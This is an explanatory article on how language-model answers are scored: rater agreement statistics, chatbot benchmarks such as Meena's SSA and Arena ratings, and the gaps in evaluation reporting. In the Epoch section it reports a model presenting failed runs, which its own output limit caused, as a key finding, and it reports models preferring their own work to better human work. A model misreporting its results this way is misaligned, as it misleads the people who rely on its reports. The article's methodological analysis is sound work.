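# Measuring whether a language model's answers are reasonable and meaningful

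## What it means for an answer to be reasonable, meaningful and grounded

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text and then writes new text in reply to what a user types. People who build or study such programs need to know how good the replies are. When a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic or a multiple-choice exam, they can check replies against a key. But most of what people ask a chatbot, such as why a cake sank or how to word a complaint to a landlord, has many acceptable answers. Scoring those answers requires a standard for what makes one good, and the field has never quite settled on one.

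Good writing used to be some help in judging an answer, because machines were bad at it. Van Miltenburg and Lin's overview of the field, *Natural Language Generation* (2025), explains that older systems, which followed hand-written rules, tended to produce accurate but often clumsy text. Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, tend to produce text that reads well but is sometimes false. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee both accuracy and fluency at once.

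Scores also affect how models are trained. After learning from raw text and example answers, most models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to give answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. If raters reward the wrong qualities, the next model's answers will probably show more of them.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice that sat on the kitchen counter overnight is still safe to eat. The table scores five possible replies.

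| Reply | Fluent | Sensible | Specific | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rice the counter overnight is when not safe by eating hours." | no | no | no | no | cannot tell |
| "Rice is a staple food for more than half of the world's people." | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| "It depends. Food safety is important, so use your best judgement." | yes | yes | no | little to check | little to check |
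| "No. Rice left out overnight makes one in three people who eat it ill." | yes | yes | yes | no | verdict yes, figure invented |
| "No. The US Department of Agriculture advises throwing out cooked food after two hours at room temperature." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A *fluent* answer is grammatical and easy to read, whatever its content. Only the garbled reply is not fluent, and current models rarely write like that.

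A *sensible* answer makes sense as a reply to the question in its context. The remark about staple foods does not, but a fact-checker who hadn't seen the question would pass it because it is true and can be confirmed in any encyclopedia.

An answer is *specific* if its content is particular to the question. A rough test is to swap in a different question and see whether the answer still fits. "It depends, use your best judgement" fits questions about both old milk and wild mushrooms, so it isn't specific. Google's researchers had people rate their chatbot Meena on sensibleness and specificity.

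The last two replies are the hardest to tell apart. Both give the same verdict with the same confidence, and the invented figure arguably makes the worse reply sound better informed. Only the last reply is *grounded*, meaning that evidence supports it and a reader can identify and check that evidence. The text alone doesn't show whether a reply is grounded, so someone has to check the evidence.

Grounded is also different from *correct*, which means true. A guess can be right by luck, like the verdict in the fourth reply. A reply can also follow a respectable source faithfully and still be wrong if the source is outdated or mistaken.

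"Reasonable" and "meaningful" are looser words, and researchers have no agreed definition of either. As a workable definition, a reply can be called *reasonable* if an informed person could defend it, given the question and what is known, and *meaningful* if it is specific enough for someone to assess as right or wrong, useful or useless. By these definitions, "it depends" is defensible but close to meaningless. The one-in-three claim is specific enough to be meaningful, but no informed person would defend it. Other definitions are possible, so when a study reports that its model's answers are reasonable, readers have to find out which definition it used.

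### An older list of the same qualities

One source of these criteria is the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate. He sorted these expectations into four categories of "maxims". Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for. Relation means being relevant. Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

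The faults in the rice replies correspond closely to Grice's maxims. The garbled reply breaks Manner, the staple-food reply breaks Relation, "it depends" breaks Quantity, and the invented statistic breaks the second half of Quality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that Grice's maxims can conflict. A speaker who lacks enough evidence may have to choose between telling the listener less than they want to know and claiming more than the evidence supports. The third and fourth rice replies are examples of these two choices. A scoring scheme that rewards only specificity therefore favours invented details, while penalising only falsehood favours vague answers such as "it depends".

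The fit is not perfect. The first half of Quality concerns what a speaker believes, which a reader cannot get from the words alone and which is an awkward notion to apply to a model. (The philosophical account of bullshit, as talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true, starts from the same place.)

### One name, fifteen meanings

Researchers use this vocabulary inconsistently, even though it is old. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues reviewed 578 papers from the main specialist meetings on text generation between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 that had people assess the text. Those papers contained 478 separate evaluations, which used 204 different names for the quality being judged. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what the raters had actually judged, as far as they could tell from the papers, they found 71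 distinct qualities.

Many names were therefore duplicates, but a single name also often covered several qualities, which is a worse problem for anyone comparing results. Papers used "fluency" in 15 different senses, "readability" in 10 and "coherence" in 8. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured. For 311 of the 478 evaluations, the paper did not give the question that raters answered. Some of the questions that were given combined qualities, such as how grammatical *and* readable a text is, which left each rater to decide how much weight to give each one.

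The figure of 71 is less certain than it looks, because Howcroft and colleagues found poor agreement among their own annotators about which quality each evaluation measured. Agreement was between 0.12 and 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. They blame this partly on vague papers and partly on cases where one name covered several qualities. Another team might well have arrived at 60 or 90. This uncertainty does little to excuse the field, though, since the low agreement is itself a sign of how little the papers disclosed.

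The list of 71 has no entry for "reasonable" or "meaningful", though "meaningful" appears in the definition of coherence and as an example of a property that a system's designer might want its text to have. The list does distinguish two senses of "correct" that are easy to confuse. Text can be correct relative to its input, as when a summary preserves everything in the original document, or correct relative to the outside world. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is correct only in the first sense.

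The survey appeared almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the habit has persisted. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) compare three 2020 papers that all report "fluency". One defines it only as "judging the question fluency". Another uses it to mean grammatical and well-formed. The third uses it for text that follows the grammar and also "accords with the correct logic", which concerns content. A model could improve on the second measure and get worse on the third. Belz, Mille and Thomson propose a standard list, now of 111 qualities, to which researchers can map the names they have used.

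The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a fluency score from 0 to 4 that combines linguistic quality, coherence and readability. It helps that a separate score measures how well the response follows the instruction. But because fluency is a single score, an elegant reply that contradicts itself and a clumsy but coherent reply could both get a 2.

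### Reliability, validity and confounders

Any score can be judged on its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, such as two raters' scores for the same answers. *Validity* is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters who both prefer long answers can agree closely, but their agreement is not evidence that long answers are better.

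Length in that example is a *confounder*, a feature that changes the score without being the quality measured. A confident tone is another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method) and describe a less obvious one. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format. A correct answer in the wrong format is marked wrong, so the score also depends on how well the model follows the format. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, which would show how much of the failure is due to the format.

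Validity is hard to establish for a quality that has no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness", which has several competing definitions or no clear one. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These figures are approximate because they rest on expert judgement, and agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on the 46 papers that two reviewers read.

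Papers often report automatic scores without saying which quality they measure, let alone defining it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, checked 50 papers by hand for uses of an automatic metric, a formula or program that assigns text a score. Only 21% to 36% of those mentions stated which quality the metric was for, depending on which of two annotators did the counting. The rest were presumably measuring "quality" in general. Such a score can be reliable, since a formula gives the same output every time, but no one can say whether it is valid without knowing what it is meant to measure.

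### Why 92% agreement can be weak evidence

Reliability is harder to measure than it sounds. With modern models, having two people rate the same answers and counting how often their ratings match doesn't measure it well, for a reason that takes a little arithmetic to explain.

Two raters each label 100 answers as sensible or senseless. They agree that 90 are sensible and 2 are senseless. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of them senseless. Their 92% agreement looks excellent.

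Each rater, though, said "sensible" 94 times. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would both say "sensible" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the answers and both say "senseless" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%. They would match 88.7% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the commonest *chance-corrected* measure of agreement, subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

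κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance, so 0.29 is low. If the same two raters had judged a balanced set of 100 answers, agreeing that 46 were sensible and 46 were not, and disagreeing on 8, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

The counts make the low kappa easier to believe. The second rater agreed about only two of the six answers that the first rater found senseless. Someone who marked every answer "sensible" without looking would match the first rater on 94 answers, more than the second rater's 92, but kappa would be exactly 0.

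Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 also correct for chance agreement. Alpha can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, and on the original hundred answers it also comes to about 0.29. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so that a lopsided set of labels does not lower the result, and on the same answers it comes to 0.91. It is debatable whether this fixes the problem, since AC1 would give the box-ticker 0.94. Kappa's low figure is more useful for someone who wants to know whether raters can spot the rare bad answer, and the four raw counts are more useful than either kappa or AC1.

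*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for kappa's critics. The researchers had a language model break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two tax-law experts then scored 28 of the summaries from 1 to 5. Their scores for form (coherence, readability and legal terminology) were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than a point apart. Yet kappa was −0.11, nominally worse than guessing, while AC2, the version of Gwet's measure for graded scales, was 0.98. Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 more faithful because kappa becomes unstable when nearly every score is the same.

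The reported averages, 4.86 and 4.93, are enough to reconstruct the ratings. One expert gave four summaries a 4 instead of a 5, the other did so for two, and they never marked down the same summary. AC2 correctly reflects that the experts rated the summaries similarly, since a 4 and a 5 are close, while kappa correctly reflects that they did not agree at all on which ones were weaker. Neither statistic could show whether these experts would have recognised a badly written summary, because the model had not produced one.

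Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluating dialogue ask human raters about fluency much less than they used to, probably because modern models write well enough that the question no longer tells systems apart. But models still give answers that don't make sense or aren't grounded, and these can do harm. When such answers are uncommon, a study can report that 94% of answers were sensible and that its two raters agreed 92% of the time, even though both raters doubted only 2 of the 10 answers that either one doubted. To learn whether raters can catch bad answers, a study has to include enough of them, even if that means adding some deliberately.

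## How people rate answers: labels, scales and comparisons

The most direct way to find out whether an answer is sensible or specific is to ask people. Whoever runs the study has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to turn their votes into a score. Each of these choices can change which model scores best.

### Two yes-or-no questions

One early design dates from 2020, when chatbots still talked nonsense fairly often. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested how close Google's chatbot Meena came to human conversation. They collected 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns, such as "Do you like cats?", and had Meena and other chatbots supply the next line. Five crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged each reply.

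A worker first decided whether the reply made sense in context. Workers were told to answer no if anything seemed off, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, the worker then decided whether it was specific to that context. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific, but one about Roger Federer is. A reply that made no sense automatically counted as not specific.

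The score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), is the mean of the two percentages. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 replies, of which workers find 45 sensible and 30 specific:

SSA = (45/50 + 30/50) / 2 = (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%

In effect, a senseless reply scores zero, a sensible but vague one half a point, and a sensible and specific one a full point. Another chatbot could also reach 75% with 38 sensible replies, 37 of them specific, but the average would not show that it gave 12 senseless replies instead of 5. Two older chatbots in the study, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%, though Mitsuku made sense more often (72% against 68%) and Cleverbot was specific more often (45% against 40%).

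To show why the second question was needed, the researchers built a control called GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, so GenericBot ranked higher on sensibleness alone. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

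Averaging only halves the reward for uninformative answers, though. GenericBot's 35% is higher than the 31% that XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot, scored in the same study. The comparison is rough because XiaoIce was chatting freely in Mandarin and its makers said the testing conditions put it at a disadvantage. But any scheme that gives half marks for "I don't know" will have this problem to some degree.

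### What Meena's score measured

Fixed openings favour chatbots that handle those openings well, so Adiwardana and colleagues also let workers chat with each system about anything they liked. In these open chats, the best version of Meena scored 79% and people talking to each other scored 86%. The human score is the average of 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity, which was lower because people don't always have something particular to say.

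The human figure also came from somewhat easier conditions, because the people in those conversations knew they were talking to a person. People who know they are talking to a chatbot sometimes say odd things to test it. Cleverbot scored 44% on the fixed openings and 56% in free chat, possibly because in free chat it could steer towards familiar topics, and because greetings and goodbyes, which it handled well, made up a good part of a short conversation.

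Individual workers often disagreed. Their labels for Meena's replies to the fixed openings matched 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. But when the researchers repeated the whole evaluation seven times, with fresh replies each time, the SSA had a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, because random disagreements cancel out over more than a thousand replies. Such a score can therefore be reliable for comparing two chatbots but a poor guide to any single reply. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that most workers share.

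As a check on validity, Adiwardana and colleagues asked workers a different question, whether each reply looked like something a person might say. Chatbots with a higher SSA also did better on this question, and the fit across systems was very close (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight line). This is good evidence that SSA measures human-likeness, which is what it was for. (SSA also followed perplexity, an automatic measure of how well a model predicts text.)

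However, a human-like reply can still be ungrounded. In one published example, a conversation about favourite islands, Meena said of Fiji, "I've been there once". Workers labelled the reply both sensible and specific. It deserves both labels as an imitation of a person, but Meena had never been to Fiji. The instructions told workers to reject anything factually wrong, but they relied on common sense to judge this, so they could miss false claims that sounded plausible.

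### What LaMDA added

For Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) kept sensibleness and specificity and added *interestingness*, which covers replies that are witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity. They also added *safety*, which meant avoiding harms on a written list, and *groundedness*. When LaMDA played a particular role, such as a music recommender, raters also judged whether it was helpful and stayed in the role.

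Groundedness is the number of replies whose claims about the outside world can be supported by authoritative sources, divided by the number of replies that make such claims. *Informativeness* divides the same number by all replies. If 20 of a chatbot's 50 replies make claims about the world and sources support 12 of those, groundedness is 12/20, or 60%, and informativeness is 12/50, or 24%. If the chatbot, like GenericBot, raises its score by being overly cautious, so that only two of its 50 replies make claims and both are supported, groundedness rises to 100% but informativeness falls to 4%.

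Raters can decide whether "That's nice" is specific without looking anything up, but rating groundedness means deciding whether a source supports a claim, which takes a search or knowledge that most crowd workers don't have.

### Scales and choices

No format for rating answers is close to being standard. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent language-technology papers in which people judged longer pieces of generated text. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, choices between two answers in 22%, Likert scales (a few graded steps, such as "poor" to "excellent") in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. Some papers used more than one format.

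A scale records how good a rater thinks one answer is, but raters differ in strictness. For example, a strict rater might give a good answer 3 out of 5 and a poor one 2, while a lenient rater would give the same answers 5 and 4. If the strict rater scores only the good answer and the lenient rater only the poor one, the poor answer gets the higher score, 4 to 3. In a *pairwise comparison*, each rater sees both answers and chooses the better one. Both of these raters would choose the good answer, because the comparison cancels out their personal strictness.

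Comparisons also help when nearly all the answers are good. The tax-law experts in Piccioli and colleagues' study gave most summaries full marks for form. If they had compared the summaries in pairs, they might have found differences that the scale couldn't record.

A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, because an answer can win by being excellent or just by being better than a poor one. A single vote also combines every quality the rater noticed. Shown two replies about last night's rice, "it depends" and the one with the invented statistic, a rater might well choose the second. The vote would record that it won, but not that it was more specific and less grounded. Separate yes-or-no labels for specificity and groundedness would record both differences, provided that someone checked the statistic.

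Comparing every pair also takes many more comparisons as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. People who build large rankings therefore collect votes on some of the pairs and use a formula to estimate the rest.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers.

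Arena gives each model a rating R. The formula relates the gap between two ratings to the chance that one model wins a vote against the other, leaving ties aside:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is then 1 / 1.56, or about 64%. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, a 20-point lead about 53%, and a 200-point lead about 76%. The chance depends only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change it.

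A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable under the formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. With two models and no ties, if A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, the best fit is a gap of 100 points. With many models, the formula also predicts how votes would split between pairs that have rarely been compared. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time.

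That prediction assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale of quality. The prediction could fail if, for example, A is better at code, C is better at poetry, and the people who compared them wanted poems. Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of prompt, which helps, but the overall rating is still an average over whatever its visitors chose to ask.

The formula's scores also lack a zero point. Arena's original ranking code counted "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so it had the same effect as a tie between two excellent answers, even though it was the only vote that recorded a judgment of absolute quality. A model could rise in the ranking while the share of its answers that anyone would call reasonable stayed the same.

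Visitors who judge replies to their own prompts know what they wanted, which helps them judge something like a complaint letter. They are less reliable on factual questions, which people often ask because they don't know the answer. They probably can't spot an invented figure, and a confident tone may sway their vote.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

Voters tend to favour long answers with headings and bullet points. In 2024 Arena introduced *style control*, which tries to estimate how much of a model's success is due to such features. It adds terms for style to the rating formula. Written in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), the adjusted version is roughly:

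log-odds(A beats B) = gap in ratings + (weight × difference in length) + (weights × differences in formatting)

The formatting terms count headings, lists and bold text. Each difference is divided by the two answers' combined total, so a 600-word answer and a 200-word answer have a length difference of (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. This example is simplified, as Arena counts tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and rescales the differences. Arena fits the ratings and the weights together, using all the votes.

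Suppose the fitted weight for length is 0.5. The longer answer then gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 added to its log-odds, which turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. A model that usually writes three times as much as its rivals would lose about that many points after the adjustment, because those wins are attributed to length.

Of the features Arena examined in its 2024 analysis, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and some other small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

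Style control is a reasonable correction, but it may remove part of the advantage that some long answers earn by containing more useful information. It also adjusts only for the features someone chose to measure. If the formula counts only words and formatting, a model that wins votes by flattering people would keep that advantage.

### The argument over Arena's fairness

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that some large companies could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to give answers that Arena's voters like.

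Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's measured rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high through luck alone. A 15-point lead corresponds to only a 52% chance of winning a vote, but it can change the order of the leading models when their ratings are close.

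Arena replied that private testing was open to all developers under a published policy and helped developers find the version people liked best. It also objected to the paper's simulations, arguing that versions differ in quality, so the one that scores highest out of ten may do so because it is better. It pointed out that the paper's evidence on training with Arena data came from a separate test judged by a model rather than by Arena's voters.

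Arena has a fair point about luck, since a lucky rating will fall as the released model collects new votes. Choosing versions by what voters like is harder to defend as a way to get better answers. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on Arena. The version Meta had released for download ranked around 32nd when it was tested. Even if voters did prefer the experimental version and their votes were counted correctly, that doesn't make its answers better grounded.

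### Agreement falls as the question needs more interpretation

Raters agree less on some questions than on others, whatever the format. Adiwardana and colleagues ran several pilot rounds before settling on two questions, partly because raters agreed less on more subjective ones. Of the two they kept, raters agreed less on specificity.

In *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a model's reasoning for a multiple-choice question, with the final answer removed. They chose the answer the reasoning led to, or "inconclusive". In the same task, they also judged whether the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question and whether it was logically coherent.

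| Study | What raters decided | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | Which answer the reasoning leads to | 80% | 0.70 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether it contains enough information | 79% | 0.53 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether it is logically coherent | 70% | 0.39 |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Whether a reply is sensible | 76% | 0.42 |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Whether a reply is specific | 66% | 0.30 |

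Rows are safer to compare within a study than across the two studies, which used different materials and statistics. The top two rows have almost the same raw agreement, but the first task had more answers to choose from, so chance matches were rarer. Based on the two columns, guessing would have produced about 33% agreement on the answer and 55% on whether there was enough information.

Ovalle and colleagues collected only 72 annotations, with two annotators for each portion of the material, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.39 could easily be chance. The order of the three criteria is still what one would expect, because annotators can agree on an argument's conclusion and disagree about whether the argument is coherent.

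Agreement drops more sharply in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026). The paper studies mathematics answers in eleven languages and defines a failure called "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. A language model inspected the answers, and native speakers judged 179 of them. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but their agreement on whether a wrong answer showed Compositional Collapse was barely better than chance (kappa 0.093).

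The rest of the study suggests that differing instructions, not just people's difficulty in judging reasons, may explain the inspector's low agreement with human raters. When a second native speaker per language judged the wrong answers, the two humans' agreement was 0.659 on the 121 cases where the second gave a definite label. When Beesetty gave the inspector the exact instructions the humans had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases it labelled definitely.

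Most of the gap came from how the question was worded, since the inspector had been working with a broader definition and a different example. Study designers can fix wording. Interpretation still had some effect. The second group called 21 of the 142 cases "unclear", and leaving those out makes human agreement look higher. The correctness question was also about as easy as such questions get, because everyone had the right number in front of them.

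Beesetty found another problem in the step from labels to scores. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one kind of error, but the scoring program checked for the kinds in a fixed order and gave each failure only the first label that matched. Depending on the order, Compositional Collapse made up from 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, even though the underlying judgements were the same. Reporting every label that applies avoids this, though the percentages then add up to more than 100.

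Disagreement between raters can also reveal mistakes in the questions. In one pair of problems, the inspector reported the failure about four times as often as the native speakers did. Beesetty investigated and found that the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause, so the models had been solving a different problem from the one the official answer was for. If he had taken a majority vote or published the average, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

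### What papers leave out

Scores depend heavily on wording, the number of raters and how disagreements are handled, so readers need these details to interpret them. Mei and colleagues listed 20 items that a paper could report and looked for each one in the 284 papers, which came from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The items included the instructions to raters, the number of raters, their pay, how well they agreed, and how the researchers resolved disagreements.

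The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all of them. Some items don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

| Item | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people judged | 98% |
| Number of answers judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about half |
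| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |

Nearly every paper names the quality that people judged, but a name like "fluency" can have many meanings, and a reader can't tell which one the raters had in mind without seeing their instructions. Among papers that gave some information about their raters, 13% used their own authors as raters, who presumably preferred one of the systems.

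Small samples are also a concern. The median study had people judge 170 answers, usually with two or three raters. If 75% of 170 answers are sensible, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is about 6.5 percentage points either way. Two systems, each scored on a separate set of 170 answers, would need to differ by roughly nine points for the gap to be clearly more than luck. None of the 284 papers included a calculation made beforehand of how many answers were needed.

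Mei and colleagues' figures are somewhat uncertain because the three assistants who helped with the reading agreed only moderately with the lead authors on yes-or-no items (kappa 0.51, measured on five papers). But Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any mention of an item, however slight, so a stricter count would make the papers look worse.

The same audit shows that human ratings are becoming less common in research on longer generated text. Papers about such text grew from around 30% of the main conferences' output in 2023 to about half in 2025, but the share of all papers that had people judge it stayed at around 20%. More researchers now use language models to judge the text and people to check the models' judgments. Those human ratings are a weak check if readers can't tell what the people were asked.

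### Grading against a workplace standard

Raters can also judge whether an employer would accept the work, instead of using general words like "sensible". The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric (a list of criteria) that set out the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A model's score is the share of criteria its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

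The two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

One of their examples shows an error that an expert can see but an ordinary rater would probably miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would find a specific claim with a real number behind it, which is a good answer by most of the criteria described so far. To see that the claim is wrong, the reader has to know how the experiment was set up and that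 an answer can be empty because the model reached its output limit.

Averaging can hide errors of that kind, because an answer with a fatal mistake may fail only one criterion on a long list. One remedy is to have experts decide how much each part matters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) used expert weights in a test on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. The best model beat human practitioners on the multiple-choice questions, but all the models were weakest on where to stow cargo and what to keep apart, where a mistake can start a fire at sea. Weights help, but readers still need separate results for those topics.

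Pairwise comparison can also set a workplace standard if one side is always a professional's work. In the Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI systems attempt real freelance projects, and people compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Because the professional's work is always acceptable, AI work that matches or beats it meets a fixed standard, whereas a win on Arena shows only that one model's answer was preferred to another's.

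Epoch repeated its exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of using them to grade answers.

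No model passed, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always look out of reach.

The 17-point gap is more surprising, since the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading may have picked up a real difference in quality that the benchmarks missed. But the grading also reflects one organisation's idea of good work. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, a single task can also move the average by up to nine points.

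## Why confident, polished answers mislead human raters

A rater can see within seconds whether an answer is fluent, well organised and confidently worded, but checking whether it is true takes longer. To check the claim that rice left out overnight makes one in three people ill, a rater would have to search for the figure and, if they found no source, decide whether the model invented it or the source is obscure. Researchers often pay raters by the task, so every minute of checking lowers a rater's hourly pay.

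Polished writing is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. People who write clearly and confidently about a subject often know it, so it isn't foolish for raters to judge by appearances. But a language model can write equally polished text whether or not its claims are true.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Many studies ask raters for a single overall score and let them decide what counts. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors such a score reflects. It listed ten errors, based partly on Grice's maxims, that would be faults in an answer to almost any request.

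| Error | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|
| Harm | unsafe or offensive content |
| Poor fluency | mistakes in grammar or spelling |
| Scope | opinions, or offers to do what a chatbot can't, such as make a phone call |
| Repetition | the same phrase or list item again |
| Refusal | declining a reasonable request |
| Formatting | ignoring a required format or length |
| Irrelevance | material that is off the topic |
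| Factual error | false claims, whatever the request said |
| Inconsistency | changing or misreporting information from the request |
| Contradiction | parts of the answer that conflict with each other |

The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of crowd workers marked each of 900 answers for the ten errors, yes or no. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the overall score by subtracting a fixed amount for each error present:

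predicted score = starting score − (weight₁ × error₁) − (weight₂ × error₂) − …

Each error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the method sets an error's weight to zero if it does little to improve the prediction. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four errors each appeared in under 1% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much raters mind them.

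The low weight for factual errors may mean that raters don't mind false claims much or that they don't notice them, and the regression can't show which. The regression also used other crowd workers' labels to identify answers with factual errors. If those workers missed many errors, that alone would push the weight towards zero. The explanation hardly matters to a developer who trains a model on overall scores, because false answers lose few points either way.

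Errors were certainly difficult to notice. The error checkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that workers spent less than three minutes checking two answers for up to ten kinds of error. They agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

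### The right answer to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also included mismatched controls, which are answers a model had written for a different request from the one shown to raters. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

Raters had instructions to mark a correct but irrelevant answer down for relevance, but not for factual errors or contradictions. They did mark the mismatched answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater who forms a bad first impression of an answer then expects to find other things wrong with it.

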